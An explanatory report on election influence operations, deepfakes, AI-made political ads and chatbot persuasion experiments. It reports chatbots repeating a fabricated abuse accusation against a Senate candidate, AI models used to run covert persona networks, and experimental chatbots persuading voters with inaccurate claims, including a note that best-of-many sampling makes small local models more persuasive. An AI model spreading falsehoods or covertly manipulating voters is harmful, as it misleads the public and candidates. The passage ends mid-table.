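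In an experiment on abortion attitudes, Broockman and colleagues found that the correlation between earlier and later answers was about 0.5 for a single question and 0.9 for an index of several questions. Controlling for the earlier answers would cut the necessary sample by 25 percent with the single question and by 81 percent with the index. Each further question helps less, according to *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025). Control variables from voter files and commercial databases are a poor substitute for an earlier survey. In one study that Broockman and colleagues cite, such data explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in presidential vote choice, and would have reduced the necessary sample by the same percentage.

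Asking the same question twice may make people stick to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the two designs in six studies and found that repeated questions tended to give the same results with much greater precision. Standard errors fell by 20 to 58 percent, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons that used the same method.

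Even with a correlation of 0.9, a study would need about 95,000 people per group to detect a 0.28-point shift. Nobody could randomly assign that many Americans to receive a hostile government's posts during an election and then ask them all how they voted.

Turnout is easier to study because public records show who voted, so researchers don't need a survey. The trial of Acronym's anti-Trump advertisements in 2020, with about two million voters, could detect a change in turnout as small as roughly 0.34 percentage points, judging by its confidence interval. That is smaller than the 0.56 percent of voters who would have had to stay at home to change the result in 2016. So field experiments can detect turnout effects large enough to have changed that result, at least for messages that researchers can randomise.

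The study of Russian posts on Twitter was also more precise than a simple comparison of its 1,496 participants would have been. Eady and colleagues compared each person's vote with their preference in April, and the width of the resulting interval implies a standard error of about 0.59 points. The minimum detectable effect was therefore about 1.6 points, compared with 7.2 for the idealised comparison of two groups of 750. Some of this precision depends on their statistical model, which assumes a particular relationship between the number of posts and the change in votes. Even with this precision, the minimum detectable effect was about six times the shift that could have reversed the results in the three states.

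### What an upper bound can exclude

The same study becomes much more informative when its interval is used as a bound. The top of a 90 percent confidence interval is a reasonable upper limit, since the true effect would lie above it in only 5 percent of repeated studies. Few operations reach everyone, so the limit for the electorate as a whole is smaller:

largest shift in the electorate = upper limit among the people reached × share of the electorate reached

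The top of Eady and colleagues' interval for Trump's vote was 0.78 points. That figure is an average for all the Twitter users in the study, including those who received no Russian posts, so it should be multiplied by the share of adults who used Twitter, which was 21 percent. The result is 0.16 percent of the electorate. That exceeds the 0.11 percent needed in Michigan but is less than half of what was needed in Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, and Clinton needed all three states.

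Eady and colleagues instead compare their estimates with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his closest. Michigan was closer, but Wisconsin is still the right benchmark because it was the hardest of the three states to reverse. The larger problem is that their main measure counts people who switched between the candidates, and each switch changes the margin by two votes. The right threshold is therefore 0.38 points, well inside their interval. Their conclusion holds only because most voters were not on Twitter.

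This bound leaves a fair amount of room for error. To change the result in Wisconsin, the effect among Twitter users would have had to be 1.82 points, more than twice the upper limit, or about half of all voters would have had to be on Twitter. But the calculation assumes that the study's estimate is causal and that Twitter users in Wisconsin resembled those elsewhere. It also leaves out anyone Twitter users then persuaded in person.

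The same calculation isn't possible for Facebook, because no study has measured an upper limit on the effect there. The agency's posts might have reached 126 million people. If all of them were American adults, they made up about half the adult population, and a study would have to rule out effects above roughly 0.7 points among them. If the right group is the 29 million who received posts directly, a study would only have to rule out effects above about 3 points. An accurate count of who saw the posts would help almost as much as a better measure of persuasion.

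Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) used similar reasoning about fabricated news stories in 2016, many of which had nothing to do with Russia. They showed people fabricated headlines that had circulated, along with "placebo" headlines invented for the survey. About 15 percent of people recalled seeing the headlines that had circulated, but about 14 percent also "recalled" the placebos. The difference was 1.2 percentage points, with an upper limit of 2.9. From this difference and the stories' Facebook shares, they estimated that the average adult saw and remembered about one fabricated story, or nearly three at the upper limit.

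They then calculated that, to change the result, one story would have had to convert about 0.7 percent of the Clinton voters and non-voters who saw it, making it as persuasive as 36 television advertisements (quoted in Stanford News, 2017). This makes a decisive effect look unlikely, but it doesn't measure the stories' actual effect. A shocking false claim about a candidate is news to the people who believe it, and could easily persuade more of them than one more advertisement would. It is harder to say whether it could persuade 36 times as many, particularly as only about half of those who recalled a story believed it.

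### Testing whether an effect is negligible

Rainey (2014), in *Arguing for a Negligible Effect*, says that inferring "no effect" from a statistically insignificant result is a weak argument. Equivalence testing makes a stronger case. In an ordinary test, researchers assume that there is no effect and check whether the data contradict that assumption, whereas in an equivalence test they start by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter.

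Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter in each direction, which sets an upper and a lower limit. They then run the two tests described in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, one of whether the effect is below the upper limit and one of whether it is above the lower limit. If both succeed at the 5 percent level, they conclude that the effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between the limits.

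For the Russian posts, the natural limit is 1.82 points, the shift among Twitter users that could have changed the outcome in Wisconsin. The interval of −1.15 to 0.78 lies well within that limit, so the result rules out a shift that large. If the operation had reached every voter, the right limit would be 0.38 points, and the same result would be inconclusive.

The answer depends on the limit above which a study tries to rule out effects. For people's opinions on issues, Eady and colleagues mostly ruled out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common standard for a "small" effect. In an evenly divided vote, a shift of that size is 10 percentage points, enough for a landslide. Eady and colleagues also cite field experiments in which targeted advertisements moved opinions on issues by about 0.01 standard deviations. A test with a limit twenty times as high can rule out an extraordinary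 effect, but it can't show that the Russian posts were less persuasive than ordinary advertising.

Researchers in other fields often skip this step. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) re-analysed the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading economics journals. Between 36 and 63 percent of the estimates failed an equivalence test, even with generous limits on what counts as negligible. He recommends asking independent experts or other interested people what size of effect would matter, to stop researchers from picking convenient limits after seeing their results. He wants researchers to call an estimate inconclusive when it is too imprecise to count as either negligible or important.

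### Starting from what campaigns usually achieve

A study of one operation is not the only evidence about it. Other campaigns have tried to change votes by similar means, and their results give a sensible starting estimate. Bayesian updating combines that estimate with the new study, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

updated estimate = (1 − *w*) × starting estimate + *w* × study's estimate

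*w* = *s*₀² / (*s*₀² + *s*²)

Here *s*₀ is the uncertainty of the starting estimate, expressed as a standard deviation, and *s* is the study's standard error.

For the effect of the Russian posts on Trump's vote among Twitter users, for example, the starting estimate can be 0.13 points, the average effect in the field experiments on late campaign contact. Eady and colleagues cite studies of Facebook advertisements and campaign videos that estimated an effect of 0.7 points, and suggest treating this as an upper limit for the Russian posts. Setting *s*₀ to 0.35 fits that suggestion because it leaves only a 5 percent chance of an effect above 0.7.

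The study's estimate was −0.18 points, with a standard error of 0.59, so *w* is 0.35² / (0.35² + 0.59²), or about 0.26. The updated estimate is 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.26 × (−0.18), which is about 0.05 points, and its uncertainty falls from 0.35 to 0.30. Someone who expected a small effect learns little from the study. Most of their confidence that the posts had little influence comes from the earlier experiments on other campaigns.

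The study matters far more to someone who expected a large effect. Suppose they expected an effect of 2 points, with an uncertainty of 1 point. Before the study, they would have put the chance of an effect above the 1.82 points needed to change the result in Wisconsin at 57 percent. After it, *w* is 0.74, their estimate drops to about 0.4 points, and that chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

That last figure relies on the study's standard error, which may understate the uncertainty because people choose whom to follow on Twitter. If the second person allows for this by raising the standard error to 1 point, the chance falls only to about 10 percent.

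### What "decisive" leaves out

People usually call a cause decisive if the result would have been different without it. Whether an operation was decisive therefore depends on the margin at least as much as on the size of its effect. If an operation had moved 0.4 percent of voters from Clinton to Trump in every state, it would have decided the 2016 election. An effect ten times as large would not have decided Ohio, where Trump won by 8.1 points and about 4.1 percent of voters would have had to switch.

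In a race as close as Wisconsin's, many causes are decisive at once. A television campaign, a gaffe in a debate and a late news story could each have moved 0.4 percent of voters, and each could accurately be credited with or blamed for the whole result. People who hear that a cause was decisive tend to assume it was the main cause or would have been enough by itself.

The word "decisive" also makes it easy to mistake a close result for evidence of an effect. Chicago Booth's *Did Fake News Swing the Election for Trump?* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, speculated that fake news could have changed the outcome in 2016 because the margin was "very narrow". A narrow margin means that a smaller effect would have been enough, but it is not evidence that fake news had an effect of that size.

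### Wording a claim the evidence supports

Descriptions of the Twitter study show how claims about a null result can become stronger with repetition. In their abstract, Eady and colleagues report "no evidence of a meaningful relationship" between the Russian posts and voting. A summary on their research centre's website says the posts "didn't change attitudes or voting behavior". *Reason* magazine wrote that Russia's efforts on Twitter had "no discernible impact whatsoever". Its headline, that Russian Twitter trolls did not throw the election to Trump, is easier to defend, because the data can probably exclude an effect big enough to change the winner, though not an effect of a few thousand votes.

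A few rules would prevent most of these errors, whether they inflate or deflate the threat:

- Give the range of effects that fit the data, in percentage points or votes. "Not significant" could describe an interval of half a point or of fifteen.
- Name the channel, the people and the outcome. Eady and colleagues studied posts on Twitter, so "Russian interference had no effect" claims far more than they tested.
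- Keep "no meaningful effect" for results that fall entirely within limits chosen in advance, and explain how those limits relate to the election in question. Call the rest inconclusive.
- Use "caused" or "changed" only if researchers assigned the messages at random or had some other good way to separate their effect from everything else. Otherwise write "was associated with".
- Instead of calling an operation decisive, state how many voters it would have had to move and how many it could plausibly have moved.

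A fair summary of the Twitter study would be: "American Twitter users who received more Russian posts in 2016 did not move measurably towards Trump. Unless the study is badly biased, any effect of those posts was probably too small to have changed who won. The study did not cover Facebook, Instagram or the leaked emails."

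## Did deepfakes or covert online campaigns decide any election from 2023 to 2026?

No one has shown that a deepfake or covert online campaign changed the winner of any election from 2023 to 2026. The most commonly cited cases are Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election and Romania's 2024 presidential election. There is almost no evidence about the effect on votes in Slovakia, and a Romanian court annulled the election without establishing how many voters a TikTok campaign had persuaded. Researchers counted far more AI-made advertising in the November 2026 American midterms than in 2024, but have not measured its effect on votes.

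### A fake recording in Slovakia

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia voted, a recording began to circulate online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage in the last 48 hours, which made the recording harder to rebut. Smer, the party of the pro-Russian former prime minister Robert Fico, came first with 22.9 percent of the vote, ahead of Progressive Slovakia with 18.0 percent.

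Smer had led for most of the year in polls taken before the recording appeared. Some commentators called Slovakia's election the first swung by a deepfake, because the recording appeared shortly before the vote and two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. But exit polls question people who have already voted, and their answers would already reflect any votes the recording changed, so the gap between those polls and the count was a polling error.

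Nobody knows how many voters heard the recording, because it spread partly through messaging apps such as Telegram, where outsiders can't easily count listeners. But Smer led by about 148,000 votes, so for the recording to have created that lead, roughly 74,000 people, or 2.5 percent of voters, would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. If a fifth of voters heard it (an invented figure), about three in five of the Progressive Slovakia supporters among them would have had to switch within two days, which would be an extraordinary effect for any message.

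Although Fico's party came first, he needed a coalition to take office, and the one he formed held 79 of the 150 seats. One member, the Slovak National Party, had cleared the 5 percent threshold for entering parliament by about 19,000 votes. Without it, the other two parties would have had about 74 seats, just short of a majority. A much smaller shift in votes could therefore have mattered, though it is hard to see why a recording about Šimečka would have moved people to the nationalists in particular. The third-placed party, Hlas, had enough seats to govern with either side, and its choice of Fico mattered more.

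Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik dispute in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024) that AI swung the Slovak election. They point to conditions, such as politicians who spread false claims and low trust in institutions, that had made voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation before the recording existed. These conditions explain Fico's support better than one recording does, but they don't show that the recording had no effect, because it could have changed the minds of a few thousand voters without anyone being able to tell.

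### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9 percent. He had declared no campaign spending, and much of his campaign was on TikTok. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election, after second-round voting had already begun abroad.

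According to the documents, a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had done little until then. One TikTok user paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The agencies also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems and described Romania as a target of Russian hostile activity. They thought the campaign resembled the work of a state, but the documents did not publicly prove that Russia had run or paid for it.

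The court based its decision on breaches of electoral law. It found that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage by evading campaign finance rules and using digital technology and AI without transparency, and that this had distorted voters' choices. It did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed, so the ruling is weak evidence that the campaign persuaded voters.

In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced the money for one part of the TikTok campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. Influencers had described the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, and comments under their videos then promoted Georgescu. The party said that someone had hijacked its campaign. Some of the activity people had attributed to Russia therefore began with a domestic party's money, though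 this doesn't rule out a Russian role elsewhere.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published an urgent report on such annulments in January 2025. It advised that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases, where irregularities may have affected the result. Courts should also give clear reasons and not rely on classified intelligence alone, it said. The commission warned that it is difficult to prove that online campaigning broke the law and affected an outcome. It did not rule on whether the Romanian court had been right.

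The TikTok campaign would have needed a much larger effect to put Georgescu in the second round than to determine his opponent. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so keeping him out would have taken a shift of almost four percent of the vote. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third. If the campaign took slightly more votes from one of those two candidates than from the other, it could have decided whom Georgescu was due to face, even if it was no more persuasive than ordinary advertising.

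Anger at the established parties is the main rival explanation for Georgescu's success. The authorities barred him from Romania's repeat election in May 2025. George Simion, a nationalist who had supported him, won 41 percent in the first round before losing the second to Nicușor Dan. Demand for such a candidate was clearly large, but the annulment may itself have angered some of Simion's voters, so his result cannot show how Georgescu would have done in 2024 without the TikTok campaign.

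Romania is nevertheless the one case in these years where a covert online campaign plainly changed the course of an election. It did so through the court's response, whether or not it changed many votes.

### The "year of elections"

Countries with about half the world's population held national elections in 2024, and forecasts of AI's effects on them were gloomy. That January, experts and leaders surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. Slovakia was a common example in later warnings.

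In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, reported AI-enabled interference in 19 of the 112 national elections they had examined since the start of 2023. They later identified 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. For the American election, they found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably altered the result, and explained that there was too little data on how such material affects voters. People often leave out this qualification when they repeat the finding.

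Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected, in a study for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. In the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan argued, similar fakes would have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that demand for misinformation is a bigger problem than its supply.

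Both audits relied on cases that journalists or researchers had noticed, which leaves out fakes that circulated in private groups or fooled everyone. They also counted items without measuring reach, so a fake seen by ten million people counted the same as one seen by nobody. Still, they are good evidence against the forecast of a flood of fakes. PolitiFact reached a similar view from its own fact-checks of the American campaign. Many of the misleading items that went viral were "cheap fakes", real material that people had edited deceptively without AI. Politicians also dismissed real material as AI-generated. Donald Trump falsely made this claim about a montage of his gaffes and a picture of a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters.

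### How operators use AI, and who responds

AI companies can see parts of these operations that fact-checkers cannot, because operators type their instructions into the companies' products. OpenAI's June 2025 report described a network, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts and then replies to them, so that the posts would seem to have started a discussion. Its operators also used ChatGPT to draft their internal performance reviews. A marketing company in the Philippines used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments supporting the country's president. Most of the operations in OpenAI's reports attracted little interest from real people.

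The commercial service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025 used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake personas and to decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their material went viral. This may not have been a failure, because the operators were mainly building relationships.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit reports on covert operations, which suggested that the work had gone ahead with other tools. A company that finds little activity on its own product may therefore be seeing a small part of an operation. It also has a commercial interest in describing misuse of its product as ineffective, but also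 in showing that it catches offenders.

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks and has no AI model of its own to defend, reached similar conclusions in *Cheap Tricks* (2025). It examined nine influence operations and found that AI had become a routine way to produce articles, images and video. Most of the output was poor, and few people outside the operators' own networks engaged with it. Both Graphika and the AI companies measured engagement rather than whether the content changed anyone's mind.

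To grade the impact of an operation, OpenAI and others often use Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale. Nimmo devised it before joining OpenAI, where he has led this work. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the material spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
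| 4 | Mainstream news media pick it up |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response, or to calls for violence |

In its first report on such operations, published in May 2024, OpenAI described five and placed none above category 2, which is useful evidence that their reach was limited. The higher categories are harder to interpret because they depend on how other people react, so an overreaction to a weak operation would raise its category. Romania's TikTok campaign belongs in category 6 because a court annulled an election over it, and it would belong there even if it changed no votes.

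### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks American political advertising, gives the best measure of how much campaigns used AI in 2026. It looked for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports about AI-made ads, and watched for signs of AI in the ads it already tracked. It then added up the estimated cost of running the ads it found. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gave the first total in May, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) updated it in September. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) gives the October figures, and Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the total after the election.

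| Date of count | AI-made ads | Spending | Republican share of ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | not given |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% |

The project found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search, since the project described its May 2026 count as a new line of analysis, but an increase of more than 3,000 times must be mostly real. The last figure in the table, 90 percent, looks doubtful. For the Republican share to rise from 81 to 90 percent in three weeks, Republicans would have had to release about 200 more ads while nobody else released any. Deck was summarising another outlet's report, and the 90 percent may be the Republican share of spending, which had already reached 88 percent in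 October.

The totals are probably too low, because campaigns often don't disclose AI and viewers can't always spot it. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that only 27 percent of the ads carried a disclaimer, and that 30 states required one. But the totals also overstate AI's role, because they include the full cost of broadcasting an ad even if AI supplied only a few seconds of stock footage, such as a handshake. Only some of these ads were deepfakes.

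Even $187 million was less than 2 percent of spending on all campaign advertising, which Dale Leal (2026) puts at $10 billion or more in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. Advertisers spent over $112 million on the Texas Senate race alone between 8 and 27 September, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

At the rate that Spenkuch and Toniatti estimated for presidential television advertising, one vote for every $170, the sum could still have gained 1.1 million votes across the country, before subtracting what the other side's ads gained. But without AI, the campaigns would have spent most of the money on other ads, so AI's own contribution is the difference in votes between an AI-made ad and the one it replaced. If AI made ads a tenth more persuasive, it would have added about 110,000 votes. If voters resented it, the campaigns that used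 it would have lost votes. Greenwood cites a survey in which 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to use AI to show an opponent saying something they had never said.

The sponsors of most of these ads were known, so the ads were not influence operations, although such ads can still mislead people about a candidate. The best-known examples attacked James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made one, and its spokeswoman defended it by saying that it used "James Talarico's own words" (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026). In another, from his opponent Ken Paxton, an AI-generated Talarico rewrote the Book of Genesis to say that God was nonbinary. Rogelberg calls the speech fabricated, but Dale Leal writes that it drew on things Talarico had said. A notice that AI had generated some of the video appeared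 after 20 seconds.

### The fake accusation against Talarico

The covert material was much nastier. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video in which a man claimed that Talarico had sexually assaulted him when Talarico was his teacher. The account used the name and pictures of a real former pupil, who told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never behaved improperly towards him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). A detection tool rated the two clips in the post as more than 99 percent likely to be AI-generated.

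A second video, made to look like a news broadcast, attacked Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio, by attributing invented allegations to a woman who had once interned for him. Even a crude fake can harm the people in it, and Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called this one a "fairly low-tech fake" in an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

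Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, thought both videos were probably the work of Storm-1516, a Russian network. Some of the accounts that shared them had shared the network's earlier material, and in 2024 the network had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. Graphika also linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516. Separately, Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Mark Warner and Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, told Politico that Russia was running an online campaign to discredit candidates.

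The Talarico video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Most of the operations in the threat reports got far less attention. But the figure counts views rather than people, and most viewers probably lived outside Texas.

The table shows roughly how far Talarico's margin would have fallen if some of those viewers had switched from him to Paxton. Each switch cuts the margin by two votes. The first row assumes that one in ten views came from a different Texas voter, and the second assumes that all of them did. Both switching rates are invented. For comparison, Texans cast a little over 8 million votes in each of the two previous midterms.

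| Texas voters who saw the video | 1% switch | 5% switch |
|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | 1,700 votes (0.02 points) | 8,500 votes (0.1 points) |
| 850,000 | 17,000 votes (0.2 points) | 85,000 votes (1.0 point) |

The first row is probably much closer to what happened, and even 1 percent is well above the average effect of late campaign contact in field experiments. But an accusation of child abuse is more serious than an ordinary campaign message, and this one was new to voters and appeared so late that its effect had little time to fade. The calculation also leaves out people who saw copies of the video, some of which still had hundreds of shares a week later, and people who heard the accusation from a friend or a chatbot.

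### Chatbots that repeated the accusation

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked AI products whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview, the summary at the top of Google's search results, also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the accusation.

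Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US government's centre for countering foreign influence, wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article. She argues that chatbots have become a new way of distributing propaganda, because they give a claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". For some hours after a false claim appears, there are no reliable articles about it, so a chatbot that searches the web finds mainly the claim itself. Researchers call this a data void, and it has affected search engines for years. Brandt notes that Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident, without aiming at chatbots.

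Chatbots do much better with older falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July they put the questions to six popular chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

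NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. In this comparison, an AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's did not. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is a fair point about how often people see such answers, but it doesn't affect whether the answers were right.

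These results are consistent with what happened to Talarico. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in NPR's test, and nearly all had been online long enough for others to write about them too. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. A fake released shortly before an election creates those conditions, so an average over older stories will understate the problem.

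The difference between NPR's results and those of a 2024 NewsGuard test may owe as much to the questions as to any improvement in the chatbots. NewsGuard put 570 prompts to ten chatbots, and 152 of the answers contained Russian disinformation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. Another 29 repeated a false claim with a disclaimer. NewsGuard explains that one of its three types of prompt explicitly asked for disinformation. NPR's test had no equivalent.

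None of these tests measured how many people saw such answers. NewsGuard showed that three products would repeat the accusation to someone who asked about it, but nobody has published how many Texans asked. Those who did had probably already heard the accusation, so the chatbot's answer would have served as confirmation. How many people use chatbots for political questions and how much the answers influence them are separate questions.

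### What Talarico's victory can show

Before the election, experts mostly warned about harms other than a changed result. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters might be influenced by an ad even when they recognised it as AI-made, or might stop believing anything. PolitiFact quoted a warning that candidates would have to spend time answering false stories. These were informed judgements about what could happen, and none included an estimate of how many votes might be affected.

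Talarico won. Democrats did better than the polls had predicted and took control of both chambers of Congress, according to Open Measures' *After the Vote*. Within weeks, assessments of AI's role turned optimistic. Javaid's headline, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), flatly denies any effect on voters. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) is more careful, because "did not seem to" allows for an effect that nobody noticed.

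The result of a race cannot tell us whether a fake had an effect on it:

margin with the fakes = margin without the fakes − votes the fakes cost him

The election gave us only the number on the left, Talarico's actual margin. If he would have won by, say, three points without the fakes, he would still have won whether they took half a point off his margin, had no effect, or disgusted people and brought him extra votes and donations. His victory rules out only the possibility that the fakes lost him more votes than he would otherwise have led by. A defeat would have been just as uninformative, though many people would surely have blamed the video for it.

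The fact that Democrats beat their polls is weak evidence about whether deepfakes affected the results. Polls can be wrong by several points for reasons unrelated to AI, and in 2026 they generally underestimated Democrats, including where no one had circulated a fake. Comparing races with and without AI-made ads would not settle the question either. Most of the ads were Republican, and Republicans had a bad year, so the ads would seem to have hurt the party that used them even if they had helped. Campaigns also choose where to spend their money, and may run riskier ads in races they fear losing.

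The fake video probably lost Talarico few votes, since few Texans are likely to have seen it and most political messages persuade hardly anyone. This estimate is based on the video's likely reach and on earlier experiments, so it would be the same if he had lost. Stating as fact that AI ads "didn't sway voters" is threat deflation, because nobody compared the votes of people who saw the ads with those of similar people who didn't.

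Experts who spoke to CNA thought the real damage might have been lost trust and deeper social divisions, but there is little measurement of either so far. Open Measures, which monitors social media, saw many rumours of election fraud on polling day, but they subsided after Trump told *The New York Times* that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts suggesting the election had been dishonest, but these gained little traction online. How quickly the rumours faded suggests that Trump's words affected trust in this election more than any fake did, although counting posts is a crude way to measure what people believe.

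## Does AI's persuasive power in experiments carry over to ordinary use?

Current evidence suggests that only a small part of AI's persuasive power in experiments carries over to ordinary use. In experiments, chatbots instructed to argue a case have changed more minds than campaign advertisements, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. But the researchers paid people to sit through a political argument. When researchers gave people a chatbot for everyday use and had it argue covertly for eight weeks, it moved opinion about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. People seldom raise politics with a chatbot, and a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument.

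### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), reports the largest experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, then rated it again. The average chatbot moved their ratings 9.4 points compared with a control group. A ten-point shift doesn't mean that a tenth of people changed sides, because someone who goes from 20 to 30 still disagrees.

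Conversations with an AI model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, although Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive messages. The table shows how much other changes added to persuasiveness.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different final training | 3.5 |
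| Writing at least 12 replies each turn and sending the one a second model rates most persuasive (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Claims did not have to be accurate to persuade people. When told to rely on evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But making false claims did not seem to help, since a model that the researchers told to invent evidence made slightly more of them and was no more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

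The third row of the table matters more for misuse than the first. Choosing among candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. An operator can run a model that size on their own computer, where no AI company can refuse a request or close an account.

### Choosing between candidates

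Opinions about policies may be easier to move than opinions about famous politicians. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could change people's opinions of candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points.

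These effects are all larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements. The smaller American effect makes sense if voters respond to new information, because most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump. More than a month later, Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained, similar to the 36 to 42 percent that Hackenburg's team found for policy issues after a month.

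Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That could have made them more resistant than unsuspecting users, but they had also agreed to pay attention, which could have had the opposite effect. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that the models were "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

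### AI against debaters and canvassers

It is easy to be more persuasive than an advertisement, since advertisements can't reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled people who could reply. In the parts of the study that measured opinions, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text and weren't told whether their partner was human.

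The human persuaders included the best performers from a four-round tournament among 1,154 online survey workers. They also included 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

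| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
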